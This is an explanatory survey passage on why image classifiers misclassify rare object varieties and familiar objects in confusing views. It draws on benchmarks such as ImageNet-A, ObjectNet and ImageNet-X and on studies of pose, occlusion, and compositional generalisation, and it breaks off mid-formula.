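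The closest evidence on unusual varieties comes from *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained image-text models on up to 100 billion examples. At that scale, results hardly improved on many common test sets, which consist largely of Western pictures, but they still improved on tests of cultural diversity. Some of those gains presumably come from everyday things, such as food or clothing, in forms that Western collections seldom include.

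Wang and colleagues also warn that developers may lose this diversity when they filter out low-quality pictures. One common filter uses CLIP to check whether a picture matches its caption. If CLIP doesn't recognise a rainbow bagel, it may rate the picture a poor match for the caption "bagel", and the filter will then remove it from the next model's training data.

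## Tricky cases: familiar objects in confusing views

A classifier can also misclassify an object that appeared hundreds of times in its training data, if the photograph shows the object in a way that was rare in that data. The cause may be misleading surroundings, awkward framing, an odd viewpoint, poor light or likeness to another class, and often several of these act together. For example, a seeded bagel looks like a doughnut only when its seeds face away from the camera.

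### What typical pictures teach a model

People photograph things in habitual ways. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large collection of 3D models, notes that hardly anyone would crouch on the floor behind a television to photograph it. A training set made from people's photographs will therefore contain very few pictures of the backs of televisions.

Classifiers also learn to rely on an object's surroundings. A training label applies to the whole photograph and doesn't mark which part is the object, so any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss. While looking through tens of thousands of photographs that classifiers got wrong, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, wood with nails, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchins, a species of monkey.

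A rough calculation shows how surroundings alone can produce high confidence. Suppose that a model has 1,000 equally common classes, and that a feeder appears in 40 per cent of the training photographs labelled "hummingbird" but in only 0.01 per cent of the others. Given a feeder and nothing else, the odds that the label is "hummingbird" are:

odds = (1 / 999) × (0.40 / 0.0001) ≈ 4 to 1

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a confidence of 80 per cent. If the photograph also has a blurred green background, and such backgrounds are three times as common with hummingbirds as with other classes, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. The calculation uses no information about the bird itself. These figures are invented, and a network does not work out odds explicitly, but training with cross-entropy pushes its confidence towards proportions like these. The reasoning is sound for the training photographs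 but fails for a photograph of a goldfinch on the feeder.

Texture and colour can mislead a model in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues report that classifiers mistake metal for sundials, and thin radiating lines for harvestmen, a kind of long-legged arachnid. In one demonstration, a classifier confidently labelled a photograph "banana", then gave the correct label after they changed the photograph's colours.

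Earlier experiments had suggested that classifiers rely too much on texture and too little on shape. One proposed fix is to train on pictures whose textures come from paintings, so that texture no longer predicts the label. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, accuracy on their difficult photographs rose by only 0.13 percentage points. Either texture is not the main problem in those photographs, or this training does little to reduce classifiers' reliance on it.

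### What ImageNet-A isolates

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 difficult photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues selected by adversarial filtration. They included at most 15 examples of any one confusion between two classes, because some, such as Persian cat and lynx, would otherwise have dominated. ImageNet-A therefore shows a wide range of mistakes but not how common each one is.

The choice of classes makes the set useful for studying tricky cases. Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that a mistake between any two would be glaring. Calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier says less about a classifier's faults than calling a Persian cat a candle. They left out several kinds of class:

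- rare ones, such as "snow leopard"
- ones whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as "iPod"
- vague ones, such as "spiral"
- ones that often form the backdrop of a picture, such as "valley"
- ones that tend to appear together, such as "bee" and "honeycomb"

(The paper's appendix prints two different lists of the 200 classes. The first includes the snow leopard, but the second does not, and only the second includes the American alligator, which the paper uses as an example.)

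A failure on ImageNet-A is therefore unlikely to come from a rare class, though the dataset can still include unusual varieties of common classes. The selection also removes most confusions between near-identical classes, so ImageNet-A provides little evidence about errors caused by similarity between classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50, which they had not used to filter the photographs, and it classified 2.17 per cent of them correctly. They estimate human accuracy at about 90 per cent, but that estimate is for their own graduate students, who had memorised the classes to build the set. Most people would probably score lower.

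As noted earlier, ImageNet-A is not purely a set of confident errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, give the confidences for three of its photographs, using a classifier called ResNeXt-50:

| Correct class | Label given | Confidence in that label | Confidence in the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stingray | Volcano | 0.878 | 0.03 |
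| Lynx | Park bench | 0.728 | 0.0007 |
| Garter snake | Stone wall | 0.322 | 0.0005 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the first two are confident errors and the snake is a known unknown. At 0.90, none is a confident error. The three examples show that the set contains both types, but they were chosen for a figure, so they cannot show which type is more common.

### Misleading surroundings

Li and colleagues suspected that the surroundings caused much of the misclassification. They compared the stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet-A with those in ordinary ImageNet. The ImageNet-A animals took up less of the picture, often had clutter around them, and sometimes appeared in odd places, as when a stingray was on the shore or in the air.

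They then used a method called Grad-CAM on 100 random photographs from ImageNet-A to estimate which regions had contributed most to each label. In about 70 per cent of the misclassified photographs, the highlighted region did not overlap the object. For the lynx labelled "park bench", the highlighted region was the wooden bridge under the animal.

Such maps are only estimates, and Li and colleagues judged the overlap by eye. Cropping gives stronger evidence. Ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects, and the researchers discarded 127 photographs, some because the labelled object was missing or unrecognisable. They cropped the other 7,373 to these boxes and ran the classifiers again.

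| Classifier | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp training | 44.7% | 59.6% |

Cropping removes the surroundings, but it also enlarges the object, because the classifier stretches every picture to a fixed size. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by running ResNet-50 on crops that kept the object close to its original size, and accuracy was 16.9 per cent. They conclude that about two thirds of ResNet-50's improvement came from removing the surroundings and the rest from enlarging the object.

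The two-thirds figure is doubtful. The filter kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so ResNet-50 scores zero on the whole photographs, and almost any change to them would raise its score. ResNeXt-101 was not used to select the photographs and still gained 29 points, which is good evidence that surroundings and size together matter. But Li and colleagues separated the two effects only for ResNet-50.

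In practice nobody will draw boxes by hand, so Li and colleagues used an object detector, which proposes likely boxes and passes each one to the classifier. This raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp from 44.7 to 54.0 per cent, more than half the gain from manual cropping.

### Framing and occlusion

If an object takes up little of the frame, the model may have too few pixels to identify it. A common classifier shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. An object one sixteenth as wide as the picture is then only 14 pixels across, which is hardly enough to tell a fox from a cat.

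Li and colleagues showed the effect with their crops. They grouped the objects by the length of their longest side in the shrunken photograph, then ran ResNet-50 on each group at about the original size and at twice that size.

| Longest side of the object | Photographs | Original size | Twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 to 224 pixels | 2,140 | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| 56 to 112 pixels | 2,213 | 23.8% | 31.0% |
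| 28 to 56 pixels | 2,034 | 19.7% | 37.6% |
| 14 to 28 pixels | 868 | 7.6% | 27.5% |
| 7 to 14 pixels | 118 | 0.9% | 6.8% |

Enlargement hardly helps when the object already fills the frame, but it more than triples accuracy for objects 14 to 28 pixels long. With or without enlargement, accuracy is lower for the largest objects than for medium-sized ones, probably because the largest are in the set for reasons other than size. Their pose or likeness to something else may have fooled the filter.

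Occlusion, where something blocks the view of the object, hides features that would have raised the score of the correct class, and the thing in front adds features of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a swimming American alligator. The water presumably hid most of its body, and the classifier's label jumped between unrelated classes in different frames. Other photographs of swimming alligators received the labels "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". An application that receives video could treat such jumps as a warning, even if the confidence in each frame is high.

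### People and models on ImageNet-A-Plus

To study the remaining causes, Li and colleagues made a new set, ImageNet-A-Plus. They removed photographs with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping, which left 3,286 photographs. They then cropped these so that each object filled about as much of the frame as is usual for its class in ImageNet, which is 12 per cent for a volleyball and 68 per cent for a red fox.

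The best classifier tested, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, got 35.5 per cent of the photographs right before trimming and 49.6 per cent after. ResNet-50's remaining errors included a red fox labelled "flamingo", perhaps because of its unusual shape, and a monarch butterfly labelled "apron", perhaps because of the gauze above it.

They also tested people more carefully than Hendrycks and colleagues had. Four adults studied 600 training photographs and then had to label 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The two who passed labelled 600 photographs from ImageNet-A-Plus and scored 79.5 and 76.7 per cent.

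People still outscore the classifier, but by about 29 points rather than the 88 that the ImageNet-A figures suggest. The answers also help to check the first test for a confident error, that people can read the photograph reliably. Both people were right on 384 of the 600 photographs (64 per cent), and both were wrong on 47. Some of their mistakes probably came from trouble remembering 200 classes, since half the candidates had failed on ordinary photographs. Even so, the classifiers also did best on the photographs that both people got right and worst on those that both got wrong, so part of the set seems difficult for any viewer.

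### Viewpoint and pose

When an object turns, some of the parts that identify it disappear from view and others appear. A person can often work out what the object would look like upright. A network trained on upright buses may have learned no features that respond to an overturned one.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this with 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They used a computer program to draw each object on a plain background, so that only the object could affect the label. In ordinary views, the classifier Inception-v3 was right 83 per cent of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.78, so the drawings were realistic enough for it to recognise. When the researchers turned each object to random angles and moved it to random positions and distances, the median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09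 per cent.

That figure exaggerates the problem for everyday use, because few photographs show a bus at a random angle and distance. Distance also accounts for part of the drop, since the correct answers came mostly from images in which the object was close to the camera. In a second experiment, more relevant to everyday use, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one angle at a time. The smallest change that produced an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, about the angle of a slightly tilted phone.

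Most of these errors were not confident. The typical confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones, so low confidence was some sign of an error. But confident errors occurred throughout the range of poses. Among wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.7, the 30 objects received 797 different labels, and the median object received 240. One rendered road vehicle was labelled "fireboat" with a confidence of 0.98.

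They also report that poses which fooled Inception-v3 with a confidence of at least 0.9 also fooled AlexNet in 99.9 per cent of cases and ResNet-50 in 99.4 per cent. This is limited evidence of shared faults, since AlexNet got more than 99 per cent of random poses wrong anyway. Stronger evidence is that ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7 per cent of cases, with 1,000 labels to choose from.

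More training on odd poses helped mainly with the objects used in that training. After AlexNet had trained on images of the 30 objects in difficult poses, its error rate on those objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent. On seven new objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8 to 89.2 per cent. The rate of errors with a confidence above 0.7 on the new objects fell proportionally more, from 48.2 to 33.3 per cent. These results may not hold for training on a larger number of objects.

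Newer models do better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues turned 3D models of objects from 51 ImageNet classes to 180 random angles each. They ran the images through EfficientNet-L2, a large classifier trained partly on about 300 million pictures. It failed on only 14.5 per cent of random poses. This can't be compared directly with Alcorn and colleagues' 97 per cent, because both the classifier and the test were different.

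Ollikka and colleagues then chose 147 images: 51 of upright objects, 51 of rotated objects that EfficientNet got right and 45 of rotated objects that it got wrong. People and other models picked between a right and a wrong label for each image, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The wrong label was EfficientNet's answer if it had made a mistake, and usually its second choice if it had been right.

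| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Selecting images that fooled one network puts other networks at a disadvantage. But even on the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, the five classifiers averaged only 80 per cent accuracy, while people were nearly perfect.

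People do not always recognise the object in a tricky case at once. With no background to help, they took about two seconds on average, and when they saw the image for only 40 milliseconds, they did little better than the classifiers. However, people and networks made different mistakes. All the networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", apparently because its legs look like matches, but most people saw that its overall shape ruled this out. People who glimpsed a jellyfish tended to choose "lampshade", while the networks recognised the pattern on its body.

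The multimodal models in the table date from 2024 and have since been replaced. Gemini already matched people on this test, though Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether it reasoned about the two labels as people might or had trained on different pictures. The low scores also need careful interpretation because any reply outside the two options counted as wrong, which may help to explain why Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8 per cent, below chance.

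*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), as summarised by Ollikka and colleagues, found that networks trained on rotated pictures recognise objects well when they are turned within the plane of the image, like a picture hung crooked. The networks still do poorly when an object is turned to show a different side, because rotating a flat photograph cannot reveal, for example, the back of a television.

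### Lighting

Strong or weak light can erase the edges and colours that a model relies on. Alcorn and colleagues mention a Tesla on autopilot that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky and drove into it, killing the driver. A white surface has little contrast against a bright background, so its outline is hard to detect. The viewpoint was also unusual, so light may not have been the only cause.

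There is little controlled evidence that lighting matters much. Alcorn and colleagues rendered their objects in bright, medium and dark light. For the median object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst light, which they considered a small effect. But overall accuracy was only about 3 per cent, so bad light could hardly lower it. A fairer test would vary the light on objects in ordinary poses.

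For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had annotators record how each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs differs from three typical pictures of its class. Darkness was the main difference in 123 photographs and brightness in 45, and models did comparatively well on both groups. Lighting is therefore a minor cause of errors on ImageNet, though perhaps only because people tend not to post badly lit photographs, whereas security cameras also record in poor light.

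### Likeness to another class

When two classes share most of their features, the network's decision depends on a few details, and a small change in the view may be enough to reverse it. Nothing in the new view would then lower the network's confidence, so high confidence is easier to explain in this type of tricky case than in the others.

Vasudevan and colleagues sorted a large classifier's ImageNet errors and found that nearly two thirds were confusions between similar classes. Many of these involved breeds or species that most people could not tell apart either, so they would fail the first test for a confident error.

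A model can confuse two objects that look alike only in part. The stretcher resembles a matchstick only in its legs. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise found that networks apply the label "tricycle" to bicycles and even to circles, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators. Each pair shares an obvious part or pattern, and a person would tell the two apart by how the parts fit together.

### Which causes produce the most errors

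Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried to measure the importance of each cause across ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their annotators chose from 16 factors, including pose, background, partial view and texture. For each photograph, the researchers then picked the factor that best matched the annotator's written description. They compared more than 2,200 models using an error ratio:

error ratio = error rate on photographs with the factor / error rate on all photographs

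A ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference. The ratios were highest for texture, subcategory (an unusual type or breed within the class) and occlusion. One vision transformer with an accuracy of 84 per cent had ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for these factors. It did relatively well when the main difference was pose, brightness or a partial view. The pattern was similar for nearly all the models, whatever their design or training method.

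Pose seems to do little harm to accuracy in *ImageNet-X* and great harm in *Strike (with) a Pose*, but the two results are compatible. In *ImageNet-X*, a photograph counts as different in pose if the object faces left or stands elsewhere in the frame. Training sets contain many such variations but few unusual poses, such as overturned buses.

The ratio helps identify which photographs to distrust, but a group with a low ratio can still contain many errors if it is large. Pose was the main difference in 15,031 photographs and texture in only 283. If the transformer's ratio for pose is 0.9 (an assumed figure), its error rate on the pose photographs is about 14 per cent, or roughly 2,200 errors. A ratio of 2.1 for texture gives an error rate of about 34 per cent, but only about 95 errors.

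Of the three factors with the highest ratios, only occlusion is clearly about the view. The other two, subcategory and texture, have more to do with rarity. Subcategory is what the previous section called an unusual variety, and the researchers' example of a different texture is a sheared sheep. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also report that ImageNet's original labels are least accurate for the same factors on which the best models do worst, so some of the models' apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

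Training models to fix one weakness tended to make another worse. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained several ResNet-50s on randomly altered pictures. Changing the colours made the models less sensitive to colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose. Blurring helped with texture and subcategory but also made the models more sensitive to pose. Random cropping helped with pose and partial views but made the models worse with subcategory.

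### ObjectNet

For ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, contributors photographed objects under instructions that deliberately varied the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, whereas ImageNet-X describes photographs that people happened to take. Nobody used a model to select the ObjectNet photographs, which avoids the bias of adversarial filtration. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, including 18,574 in the 113 categories it shares with ImageNet. Leading models of the time scored about 40 to 45 per cent lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

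*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that this drop does not measure recognition alone. Many ObjectNet photographs show a cluttered room with several objects, and the models received the whole scene instead of just the labeled object. A model that correctly labels a chair in the scene is marked wrong if the answer key lists "teapot". This objection is fair, and Li and colleagues' cropping results suggest that it could explain a good part of the drop. But people also point their phones at teapots on crowded tables, so the whole scene is a reasonable test of how models perform in use.

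### How far scores have risen

By April 2025 these tests had become much easier for the best models. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's image-text model of the same name averages 86.6 per cent on six image sets that researchers use to measure robustness. The separate scores are more useful than this average, which is a poor guide to tricky photographs because one of the six sets is the ordinary ImageNet test and another consists of sketches.

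| Version | Weights in the image part | Input size | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 billion | 224 pixels | 78.4% | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| L | 0.3 billion | 336 pixels | 83.5% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| G | 1.9 billion | 448 pixels | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

The largest version scores slightly above the estimated human score of 90 per cent on ImageNet-A. It also scores higher on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet, probably because ImageNet-A has 200 classes chosen to be easy to tell apart, while ordinary ImageNet has 1,000, many of them very similar. It scores 79.0 per cent on all 313 ObjectNet classes.

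Moving from the smallest version to the largest adds 7 points on ordinary ImageNet and 30 on ImageNet-A. The larger versions also take larger images as input, and small objects are a known problem in ImageNet-A, so part of the improvement may come from the extra pixels.

### Training data, methods or leaked test pictures

More varied training data helps. Hendrycks and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17 to 11.4 per cent by first training it on about ten times as many labelled photographs. In 2021, the best accuracies Li and colleagues knew of were 54.0 per cent for a model trained only on ImageNet and 83.7 per cent for a larger model also trained on a huge collection of other pictures. Both the additional data and the larger size contributed to that difference, but we can't tell from these two figures how much each contributed.

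Better training methods also help. Bolya and colleagues kept the training set fixed at 2.3 billion captioned pictures and the amount of computing roughly constant, then changed one thing at a time and measured the average over the six robustness sets.

| Change to the training | Gain on the six sets |
|---|---|
| Larger batches and more passes over the data | 1.1 points |
| A different optimiser and a higher learning rate | 0.7 |
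| Larger pictures at the end of training | 1.4 |
| A better way of encoding position in the picture | 0.9 |
| A better way of summarising the picture | 0.9 |
| Random cropping, flipping and changes of brightness and colour | 0.7 |

Together, these changes add 5.7 points without any new pictures. On ObjectNet alone, the last change raised the score by 2.4 points, which makes sense for a dataset built on varied views. Where both figures are available, each change raised the robustness average more than the score on ordinary ImageNet.

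Smaller design choices also matter. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders on the same captioned pictures. For most image encoders, enlarging the text encoder beyond a certain size made the average score worse. The models are small and the average covers 30 different tasks, so the result supports the general point about methods but doesn't show anything specific about tricky photographs.

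A third possibility is that the test photographs are in the training data. Li and colleagues warned of this in 2021, because ImageNet-A came from iNaturalist, Flickr and web searches, and developers collect training pictures from the same kinds of sources. A model trained on a test photograph with its caption may have memorized the answer.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that leakage is not the whole explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80 per cent of ImageNet-A, but it still scored below 2 per cent on the rest. Seeing similar photographs did not help that model, so leakage would probably have to involve the test photographs themselves, although a much larger model might learn more from similar ones. The second piece of evidence is Perception Encoder's 88.2 per cent on ObjectNet, which is harder to attribute to leakage than its 92.6 per cent on ImageNet-A.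 People took ObjectNet's photographs specially for the test, and its licence forbids using them to tune a model. The licence also requires anyone who posts one online to keep a red border around it, which makes stray copies easier to find.

### Whether the remaining errors are confident

A model that is 92.6 per cent accurate on ImageNet-A misclassifies about 555 of the 7,500 photographs, and one that is 88.2 per cent accurate on the shared part of ObjectNet misclassifies about 2,200. Neither score measures how many of these errors would pass a confidence threshold.

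In older tests, Inception-v3 usually had low confidence when it misclassified an object because of its pose, but it also made high-confidence errors in every part of the range of poses. The newer classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident on ordinary photographs, which should mean fewer errors above any given confidence threshold. But a model that is underconfident on average can still label a bagel as a doughnut with high confidence if the bagel looks exactly like one.

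For an image-text model such as Perception Encoder, the answer also depends on the temperature and on which labels the user supplies. A useful count would therefore need fixed labels, a fixed temperature, a confidence threshold such as 0.90, and people to check the misclassified photographs above it. Meta has released the model and both test sets are public, so most of the work would be checking the photographs.

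## Cases that are both rare and tricky

In a rare and tricky case, a seldom-seen object appears in a confusing view, like Android Police's example of a racing car in the shimmer over a hot track. A model will presumably get more of these photographs wrong than photographs with only one of the two difficulties. That would be true even if the difficulties were unrelated, so these cases form a separate category only if they cause more errors than we would expect from the separate effects of each difficulty.

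### Two ways to predict the combined error rate

Suppose a classifier has these error rates (the figures are invented):

| | Plain view | Confusing view |
|---|---|---|
| **Common object** | 5% | 25% |
| **Rare object** | 20% | ? |

The simplest prediction is that the two effects add. Rarity raises the error rate by 15 percentage points and a confusing view raises it by 20, so from a baseline of 5 per cent, photographs with both should have an error rate of 5 + 15 + 20 = 40 per cent.

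An alternative is to multiply the odds, which are the number of wrong answers for each right one. The odds are 5/95, or 0.053, for common objects in plain views. Rarity raises them to 20/80, which is 4.75 times as high, and a confusing view raises them to 25/75, which is 6.33 times as high. For photographs with both:

odds = (5/95) × 4.75 × 6.33 ≈ 1.58

error rate = 1.58 / (1 + 1.58) ≈ 61%

If researchers then observe an error rate of 60 per cent, the combination has a large extra effect on the first scale (20 points) and none on the second. On other scales, multiplying the accuracies predicts an error rate of 37 per cent, and multiplying the error rates predicts 100 per cent. A claim that being both rare and tricky has a worse effect than the two separate effects combined therefore means little without a stated scale.

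Adding the increases in error rate from rarity and trickiness is the natural choice for planning work. If a photo service expects 400 errors in 1,000 photographs that are both rare and tricky and gets 600, somebody has 200 more labels to correct. But adding can predict impossible rates when errors are common. If the error rate is 5 per cent for ordinary photographs, 60 per cent for rare ones and 70 per cent for tricky ones, it predicts 125 per cent for photographs that are both.

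Odds fit how a classifier works better than probabilities do. Suppose the right class's lead in raw score over its closest rival varies between photographs according to a logistic distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. If rarity and a confusing view each lower the average lead by a fixed amount, each multiplies the odds of an error by a fixed factor, and together they multiply the odds by the product of the two factors. A larger increase in the odds would therefore suggest that rarity makes the confusing view more damaging.

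Confident errors need a separate calculation. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs of each type, the classifier makes these errors:

| | All errors | Errors with confidence of 0.90 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Common object, plain view | 5 | 2 |
| Rare object, plain view | 20 | 6 |
| Common object, confusing view | 25 | 10 |
| Rare object, confusing view | 60 | 9 |

Adding predicts 14 confident errors in the last row and multiplying the odds predicts 26, but there are only 9. In this example, the combination causes more errors in total than adding predicts, but the model is usually unsure when both difficulties are present, so most of the errors are known unknowns.

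### Why a confusing view might do more harm to a rare object

A model trained on thousands of photographs of bagels from every side can learn that turning a bagel does not change what it is. If its only photographs of a night snake are five taken from above, it has no such evidence for the snake. It could still classify the snake correctly from a new angle if what it learned from bagels carried over. Otherwise, the same change of angle reduces its accuracy more on night snakes than on bagels.

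Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this on Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They changed every picture at random in one of three ways: rotating it, varying the brightness of the background, or thickening or thinning the strokes. For each type of change, they built 30 training sets of 7,864 pictures. The largest class in each set had 4,828 pictures and the smallest had 5, and a random draw decided which characters were common. After training, they applied new random changes to test pictures and measured how far the model's confidences moved:

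divergence = Σ p_k × ln(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the confidence in class k before the change and q_k is the confidence after it. If no confidence changes, the divergence is 0. If "bagel" falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and "doughnut" rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the divergence is 0.37. If the two confidences swap, it is 1.76.

For all three types of change, the divergence was higher for smaller classes. This was still true when the researchers showed the small classes more often late in training, although the divergence was generally lower. With this repetition, the model sees the same five pictures again but no new angles. In another test, every class had five original characters, and the larger classes differed only in having more altered copies of them. The trend remained, so the variety of views matters, not just the number of originals.

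This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't settle whether the combined effect exceeds the two separate effects. Divergence depends on how far ahead the top class was before the change of view. In an example with two classes, the change lowers the right class's raw score by 2 points. If that class's lead falls from 6 points to 4, the divergence is 0.01, but if it falls from 1 to −1, the divergence is 0.46. If small classes start with smaller leads, as seems likely, they would show higher divergence even if the change of view lowered the right class's score by the same amount for small and large classes.

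High divergence doesn't imply confident errors either. If a model goes from being certain of one class to spreading its confidence evenly over all 49, the divergence is 3.9, more than twice as high as when "bagel" and "doughnut" swap places. But only the swap produces a confident error, since the even spread is an obvious warning that the model is unsure.

### Copying views from common classes to rare ones

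Zhou and colleagues also tried to transfer the missing views directly. They trained a second network to produce varied versions of a picture without giving it the class, so that it could learn changes such as new lighting from the common classes. Then they used it to alter pictures from the small classes while training the classifier. The table gives accuracy averaged equally over all classes. Both columns use extra sampling of small classes.

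| Data set | Without generated views | With generated views |
|---|---|---|
| Characters with thicker or thinner strokes | 39.5% | 49.2% |
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, made long-tailed | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, made long-tailed | 41.0% | 42.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, made long-tailed | 17.0% | 17.4% |

The gain was largest for traffic signs, which look much the same apart from light, weather and background. When the researchers altered pictures from every class, instead of leaving the large classes alone, accuracy on traffic signs rose only to 66.2 per cent, probably because the generated pictures were poorer than the real ones and the large classes already had enough variety.

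The method brought no improvement on iNaturalist, which has 437,513 training photographs in 8,142 classes. This is the most relevant result for ordinary photographs of rare things. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generating network wasn't powerful enough for so many classes. Another possible reason is that many changes in wildlife photographs don't carry over between species. For example, learning that a bird can spread its wings doesn't help a model recognise a coiled snake.

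### Objects and views that never appeared together

A photograph can also combine an object and a view that are each common in the training data but never appear together in it. For example, a model might be trained on one car seen only from the front and another seen only from the side, then be shown the first car from the side. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, studied such pairings by arranging objects and views in a grid. They kept one cell from every row and column out of training and tested the networks on those cells.

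They then trained on an increasing number of the remaining cells while keeping the total number of pictures constant. The main sets were:

- toy vehicles photographed on a turntable, with six categories, six angles and 70,000 training pictures
- realistic computer-generated street scenes, with five car models, five ranges of angle and 3,400 training pictures
- handwritten digits in nine positions or at nine sizes, with 54,000 training pictures

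Networks trained on more pairings of object and viewpoint did substantially better on pairings they had never seen and somewhat worse on new pictures of familiar ones. The improvement could have come from closer angles, since a larger set of pairings is more likely to include a view near the missing one. To check, Madan and colleagues added the nearest angles first and the most distant last, and accuracy on the unseen pairings still rose. Their main score combines accuracy at naming the object and at naming the viewpoint, and they note that neither one alone always rose steadily.

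A network that only named the object also did better on unseen pairings than one that named both object and viewpoint using shared layers. This was not because the separate networks had more units, since they still won with an eighth as many. To explain it, Madan and colleagues scored each unit in the last convolutional layer:

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

Selectivity compares a unit's average response to its preferred category with its average response to the others. Invariance is 1 minus the difference between the unit's strongest and weakest average response to its preferred category across the viewpoints. For example, a unit that averages 0.8 for bagels and 0.2 for everything else has a selectivity of (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. If its average response to bagels ranges from 0.65 to 0.95 across the viewpoints, its invariance is 0.7 and its specialisation is 0.65.

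Specialisation and accuracy on unseen pairings both rose with the number of pairings in training, and specialisation was higher in the separate networks. A shared network must keep information about viewpoint, which makes it harder for its units to ignore viewpoint when naming the object. Ordinary classifiers only name the object, so they resemble the separate networks, the more successful design.

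Every category in these experiments was equally frequent, so the results are about rare pairings, not rare objects. They are still relevant to rare objects, because when a model has only a few training photographs of an object, those photographs probably show it from only a few sides.

### Whether more data is enough

Larger training collections usually contain both more pictures and more pairings of properties, so it is hard to tell which helps. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the two effects. They trained networks to recognise two properties of an object, such as shape and colour, each with n possible values. Each value appeared in only k pairings during training. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, a network was trained on 8 of the 16 pairings and tested on the other 8.

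Adding more values and more pairings improved accuracy on the unseen pairings, but adding more pictures of the same pairings did not. The experiments used simple shapes, digits and computer-generated objects, and the researchers picked the version of each network that did best on the test. Picking networks this way makes the successes look better than they would in practice, but it makes the finding that extra pictures did not help more convincing.

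Uselis and colleagues also prove that a network needs very few pairings if its features combine by addition. Suppose the features of a bagel seen from the side are always the sum of a "bagel" part and a "side view" part. Then:

features(bagel, side) = features(bagel, top) + features(doughnut, side) − features(doughnut, top)

The first term supplies the "bagel" part, and the difference between the other two gives the effect of moving from a top view to a side view. With features of this kind, a model that has seen each value in two pairings can recognise all the other pairings perfectly. It would then need only a couple of views of a rare object and could work out the rest from common objects.

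In their experiments, networks developed such features only when the training data was highly diverse. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance on unseen pairings but were far from perfect, which suggests that their features are only partly additive. Uselis and colleagues also searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, for adjective-noun combinations. Most never occurred, and even plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or missing.

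This is consistent with the gains from larger collections on both rare objects and difficult views, because a larger web collection usually adds new pairings of object and view as well as more pictures. A developer who buys another million studio photographs of bagels from above would probably see a smaller improvement.

### Unusual photographs and unusual classes

The experiments so far measure accuracy or changes in confidence. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, looked at overconfidence, which is confidence higher than accuracy. They measured how unusual a photograph is and how unusual its class is with two separate scores:

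unusualness of photograph x = −max over classes y of ln P(x | y)

unusualness of class y = −ln P(y)

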